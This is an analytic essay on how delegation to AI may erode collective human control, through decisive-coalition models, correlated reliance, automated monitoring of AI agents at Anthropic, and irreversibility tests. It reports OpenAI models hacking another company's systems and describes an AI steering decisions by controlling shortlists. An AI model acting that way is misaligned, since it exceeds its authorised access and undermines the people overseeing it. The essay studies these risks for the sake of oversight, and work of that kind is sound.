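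A gradual loss of control can also make it easier for someone to take power later. Suppose that ten ministries choose the same company's AI over ten years because it is the cheapest each time. Nobody has planned to take power, and the company may never misuse its position. But whoever runs it, buys it or breaks into it later could give orders to all ten. Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, hold that people are already dominated when someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. On this view, the citizens have lost some freedom as soon as the tenth ministry signs. Investigators who looked only for bad intentions would miss this, so governments also need to check how many essential services one supplier could switch off.

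## Whether personal losses add up to a collective one and can be reversed

When ten ministries end up with the same supplier, the country loses something that no single ministry gave up. Personal losses of control may combine in a similar way, or not at all. A million people could each know less about their bills while their courts and elections worked as before. People could also each gain control over their own affairs while their country became less able to make decisions collectively. Boudreaux told RAND that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, since he can now build apps and simulations, but he studies how people could lose agency as a group.

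### Coalitions that can settle a decision

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. They look at decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a choice if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

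They propose three metrics: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members a minimal coalition has, and who or what those members are. They also describe three ways AI reduces human agency. People can lose their places in a decision (disenfranchisement), AI systems can gain places (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems can shape which options reach the people who decide (agenda control).

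A hypothetical company board shows why one metric isn't enough. Five people decide by majority, so any three can settle a question. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the board has ten minimal coalitions, each made up only of humans.

Suppose the company gives two seats to AI systems. The board still has ten minimal coalitions of three, and each member still belongs to six of them. But only one of the ten is all human. Six contain two people and one AI system, and three contain one person and both systems. The three people can outvote the systems only if they all agree, while the systems need only one person's vote to form a majority.

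If the company abolishes those two seats instead, any two of the three remaining people can decide a question, so the board has three minimal coalitions of two. All three consist only of humans, so a researcher who checked only who was in them would find nothing wrong, even though fewer people now have a say.

The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Those choices include who gets a say in future, so people outside the coalition can't vote themselves back in. Who has lost control depends on who is in the coalition. A village that decided everything by unanimous vote would also meet this description, because its only minimal coalition would contain all the residents. If the coalition consists of one dictator, the end state is extreme power concentration, and if it consists of AI systems, humanity has lost control altogether.

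Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. On the mixed board, requiring at least two human votes for every decision would remove the three coalitions in which one person and both systems are enough, but leave the other seven.

### An AI system that writes the shortlist

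Suppose all five members are human again and have to choose one of eight plans for a new factory. An AI system reads the plans and shortlists two, and the board votes between them. The minutes record a free vote by five people, with the same ten coalitions as before.

The coalitions are different if we ask who can get a particular plan adopted. Previously, any three members could do it. Now the system must shortlist the plan and three members must vote for it, so every minimal coalition consists of the system and three members. All five members together can't adopt a plan the system has left out.

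| Board | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All-human coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Five people, with an AI system that shortlists | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The system could also get almost any plan it favoured adopted, without voting or lying. Suppose it knows how the members would vote, and each member prefers one plan in every pair. It then only has to pair its favoured plan with one that a majority likes less. This works for at least seven of the eight plans, because at most one plan can lose to all the others. If two did, each would have to lose to the other, which is impossible.

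The model captures this only if the analyst counts the shortlisting system, and not just the final vote, as part of the decision. On paper, the remedy can be as simple as letting any three members add a plan to the shortlist, which restores the ten all-human coalitions. In practice, the members also need to know which plans exist, as the retired woman would need to know about the other thirty-seven insurance policies.

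Human staff have always drawn up shortlists for busy boards and ministers, and nobody concludes that boards have lost control. A chairman can ask the staff what they left out and replace them. The concern is greater if nobody can explain why an AI system left a plan out, or if every company in the industry uses the same system.

A formal right to disagree can also take a lot of time to use. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US research and advocacy group, describes AI recommendations that government staff had to treat as presumptively correct. Anyone who disagreed had to justify it in writing. An official who receives 40 recommendations a week and spends two hours on each justification would need 80 hours to reject them all. She still belongs to every coalition she did before, but she has time to use her vote only occasionally.

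Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, makes the related criticism that a human "in the loop" often appears only at the end of a chain of decisions and reviews results that earlier objectives and constraints have already shaped. Coalition counts would show this if they covered the whole chain, which is harder than recording who gave final approval.

### Why personal losses might add up

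Losses are more likely to add up when many people rely on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 households each have an assistant with a 5% chance of overlooking insurance cover its owner needs. On average, 50 households go without it. If the mistakes are unrelated, the number is usually close to 50. If all the households use one model that makes the same mistake for everyone, there is a 95% chance that no household goes without cover and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still 50, but a town can help 50 families repair their houses much more easily than 1,000.

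The mistakes don't have to be identical for this to happen. If ρ is the correlation between any two of n households and p is each one's chance of a mistake, the standard deviation of the number affected is

√[n p (1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

With unrelated mistakes, this is about 7 households. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 69.

Shared advice can even make a group's decisions worse while improving each member's judgment. Suppose each of the five board members judges a plan correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority is then right about 84% of the time. If they all start following the same AI adviser, which is right 80% of the time, each member improves by ten percentage points but the board gets worse by about four. Anyone who studied the members one at a time would report a gain. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would improve the board as well,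 so the result depends on how good the shared advice is.

Some evidence suggests that reliance is already concentrated. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) traced 136.1 million pieces of public code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, to particular AI coding agents. Three agents produced 91% of them, and Claude Code alone produced 77%. The figures are rough because what counts as one piece of code differs between agents. They also omit private code and public code that carries no agent's name.

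Personal losses can also spread by reducing what a community knows. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, present a mathematical model in which good decisions need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People's efforts to learn add to the shared knowledge. Accurate personal advice from an AI agent gives people less reason to learn, so the shared knowledge shrinks. Each person who stops learning benefits from the advice but leaves everyone else with slightly less knowledge to draw on.

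MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes the model, in which moderately accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, while very accurate AI agents leave them worse off. The shared stock of knowledge also has a tipping point, because sustaining it takes continual human effort. The work is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed. It shows that personal gains could add up to a collective loss under certain assumptions, but it doesn't show that this is happening.

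One person's delegation to AI can also affect others through competition. Suppose a translator working unaided produces 2,000 words a day at 10 cents a word and earns $200. Her colleague edits AI drafts and delivers 6,000 words a day. If competition then halves the price, he earns $300 a day and she earns $100. Although she has delegated nothing, she can no longer make a living the way she chose.

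Each translator who adopts AI makes it harder for the others to refuse, so the collective loss is greater than the sum of individual decisions. The profession has lost the option of working without AI, but translators who edit AI drafts may still judge every sentence. The profession would also lose control of the translations if editors could no longer tell a good draft from a bad one, or if clients stopped paying them to check.

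### Why they might cancel out

People use AI for different purposes and want different things, so their losses of control may have opposite effects. If assistants nudged a thousand voters towards one party and a thousand similar voters towards its rival, the election result would not change. Each voter would still have lost some control over her vote, and the result would reflect less accurately what people wanted. But no party or company would have gained power from the nudging.

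Rival suppliers help too, because customers who are unhappy with one assistant can try another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) placed six companies, four American and two Chinese, in the top tier of a ranking based on which answers people prefer. As of March 2026, only 22 points separated the top four. On the ranking's chess-style scale, that gap means people prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time, so a customer would give up little quality by switching.

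Six companies are still very few for the whole world, and close ratings don't show that their models make different mistakes. If the models learned from much the same text, a customer who switches may get the same bad advice from another company. Researchers could check this by giving the models the same difficult cases and measuring how often they fail on the same ones.

Institutions can also stop losses from spreading. Dutch institutions eventually did so in the benefits scandal, but too late for many of the families falsely accused of fraud. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* puts the number of families accused at more than 20,000.

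In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter doubted that people would gradually lose control if developers could cheaply align each AI system with its designers' intentions. This doubt is plausible where the main danger is that people don't notice what is happening, since an honest AI adviser could tell them. Alignment helps less where people notice but can't afford to act. The two insurers could each have an assistant that served its owners perfectly and correctly advised them to drop their human reviewers. Such assistants might also help the insurers negotiate an agreement to keep the reviewers, if the law allowed it and each insurer could check that the other complied.

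These arguments suggest that we can't work out a collective loss just by adding up personal ones. We also need to know how correlated people's losses are, whether one person's delegation limits what others can do, and whether anyone unaffected can step in.

### Delegation inside an AI company

Companies that develop AI now delegate much of their own work to it, and some have begun to publish figures on how much. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

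By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that leading means AL4, the level at which Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

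IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. If Claude tends to overstate its own part in the work, the index will be too high. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method.

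As with any delegation, a rising share is not in itself a loss of control. The index measures who does the work, not who can redirect or stop it. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, Claude could lead every task without belonging to any decisive coalition, as long as people chose the tasks and could reject the results.

The share can also rise without people doing any less. Suppose people lead 99 tasks and Claude leads one. If the company then has Claude lead 34 additional small tasks that nobody would have had time for, Claude's share rises from 1% to 26%, though people still lead the same 99 tasks.

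The figures on supervision are more informative about control. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review and passed about 50 of them to people. Business Today reports that this second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If both figures are right, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every one or two million through this channel.

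Staff presumably see much more of the agents' work, for example when they use the results, but most of the monitoring is automated too. Human control therefore depends on whether the monitors pass on the right 50 cases, and choosing those cases is a form of agenda control. Anthropic could test the monitors' choices by having people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

Human checking can also become the slowest part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has happened with code review at Anthropic. Suppose a change takes four days to write and one to review, so review takes 20% of the time. If AI cuts the writing to 0.4 days, review takes 71%. The reviewers are as careful as before, but the company now has much more to gain from skipping them. Speeding up one part of an organisation can therefore put pressure on human control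 in another, even if nobody has delegated that control.

Outsiders have had some access to this evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, saw private company data before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

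In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is useful because an early warning is meant to come while people can still change course, but the public can't settle it without the evidence.

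### Weak influence and permanent loss

Having little influence today is different from losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses separate quantities for the two. H is how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Q is the probability that they avoid losing it permanently, given that a hazardous process, such as widespread delegation, is under way. The probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q.

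Neither number determines the other. A patient under anaesthetic has almost no influence over what happens to her but will very probably regain it in a few hours. A government might make every decision itself today, so that H is high, while the last engineers who could run its power grid without AI are retiring. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a low Q is only an estimate of risk. Showing that the loss is already permanent would require explaining why no realistic way back remains. They present H as shorthand for a concept and offer no calibrated way to measure it.

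Here is an invented example with numbers. People in a certain country have little influence. Each year there is a probability r that they regain it and a probability l that they lose it for good, and otherwise nothing changes. If these probabilities stay the same, then

Q = r/(r + l)

With r at 10% and l at 2%, Q is about 83%. Suppose a neighbouring country is in the same position, except that its people have forgotten so many skills that r is only 2%. Its Q is 50%, even though a survey of who makes decisions today would give the same results in both countries.

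Boudreaux gives RAND three reasons why a collective loss might be irreversible. The AI systems would be in control, so they would have to choose to hand power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And AI would be built into so many decisions that removing it would be costly and complicated. The retired woman faces the last two problems on a small scale but not the first, because her assistant can't stop her from cancelling it. Her case is therefore a better guide to losing control by depending on AI than to losing it because AI resists.

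Some theoretical work suggests that dependence can become irreversible quite suddenly. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model how people's capability and their delegation to AI affect each other. They assume that people need some capability and practice to learn, and that they forget what they don't use. After fitting the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, they find a critical threshold for lasting dependence. A model with these assumptions is likely to produce some kind of trap, because people with too little capability can't learn enough to recover. How near any real profession is to such a threshold would have to be measured.

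The same reasoning suggests that keeping a few experts in practice is a fairly cheap precaution. Suppose a tax office automates the work of 100 examiners but retains five. If everyone who knows the work can train two newcomers a year, the office would have 15 examiners after one year, 45 after two and 135 after three. With no examiners left, it would have nobody to train the newcomers. Retaining the five would help only if they kept handling real cases and the office could survive the three years of rebuilding.

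### Help from outside

A person who gets stuck can often get help from others who still have the abilities she has lost. The woman's niece and her bank could help her without understanding how the assistant works, because they kept skills and legal powers that she gave up or never had.

An institution can get similar help as long as others like it remain independent. A hospital whose scheduling system fails can send patients to a nearby hospital, and the tax office could borrow examiners from another country. This stops working if the nearby hospital uses the same system or the other country has also let its examiners go. Correlated reliance therefore makes many institutions fail at once and removes the neighbours that would have helped them.

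For humanity as a whole, any help has to come from parts of society that kept their abilities. But societies, unlike one person, can keep some offices unautomated on purpose, train successors for people who retire, and prepare for emergencies while most things still work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. This matters for reversal because a developer can switch off its own copy of a model but not a stolen one.

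### Whether a developer can still stop

OpenAI's training pauses of 2026 are among the few real examples of a developer holding back its systems. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At that point, people at OpenAI could still detect a serious problem, decide to stop and carry out that decision.

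The pauses are weak evidence about whether a society could withdraw AI, because stopping the training of a future model takes nothing away from the hospitals and companies that use current ones. Withdrawing a system that customers relied on every day would be a harder test. Irreversible entanglement, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, concerns that situation.

The models had also attacked another company before OpenAI acted. And the pauses didn't end development. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. This doesn't show that the pauses failed, since OpenAI may have intended them to be temporary, but it does mean they aren't evidence of whether the company could stop for years. None of the six models in the test met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work, which suggests that organisations like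 Epoch still need people for now.

Being able to stop is also different from being willing to. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Such a mechanism would be less necessary if every developer could stop alone without much loss. Ghaffary writes that the chief executives of OpenAI and Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves, while President Trump rejected new rules. A society might therefore remain technically able to withdraw AI for a long time without doing so.

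### Tests for institutions

Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how broad an AI system's authority becomes. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making. Override rates are easy to collect, but a falling rate can mean either that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking.

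Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a year. The AI gets 100 wrong, and staff catch and override 80 of them. Some years later, staff override only 16 cases a year, or 1.6%. That rate could mean that the AI now gets 20 cases wrong and staff still catch 80% of its mistakes, or that it still gets 100 wrong and they catch only 16%.

The office could tell these apart by planting known mistakes and counting how many the staff catch, as long as it corrects the rest before they affect anyone. It would need about 80 planted mistakes in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 80% to 60%. It should also record how long it takes to object, since staff who must justify each objection in writing may let through mistakes they noticed.

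The way people supervise can also change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with its AI agents. Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. Experienced users more often let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. Some of these users may have found a better way to supervise, which a measure based only on approvals would have recorded as a loss of oversight.

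Coalition records would show more about who has the final say. For each important decision, an organisation could note who could have approved or blocked it, who or what drew up the options, and whether anyone could have added another. It could also note which AI model each person consulted, because five people who consulted the same model may not provide five independent judgments. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the makeup of decisive coalitions over time, since no single change is likely to look alarming.

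Ratings of AI conversations could supplement these records but not replace them. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) rates 250,000 conversations on a five-level scale of human agency, from tasks that AI handles alone to tasks that need continuous human involvement. The middle level is an equal partnership that outperforms either the person or the AI alone. A conversation can show who did what, but not how well each would have done without the other or whether the person had the authority to reject the result.

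Planned withdrawal exercises would test reversal directly. Trials on individuals show what one person can still do alone, while an institution's exercise would also show whether colleagues can divide the work, find the old records and call in help. A hospital could switch off its scheduling system for a day and measure how long it takes to return to its normal rate of treating patients. It should compare this with how long it can safely run below that rate. If recovery takes one day in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, the hospital is becoming more dependent even if its everyday results keep improving.

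Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping expertise and institutional knowledge. Exercises held at one institution at a time would overestimate this ability if the institutions all planned to rely on the same neighbours. Several hospitals that share a supplier should therefore sometimes practise working without its system on the same day, with doctors ready to end the exercise if patients are at risk. Even then, everyone would know the system was coming back. Staff can work double shifts for a day and patients can postpone appointments for a week, but they could not keep doing so if the supplier had gone for good.
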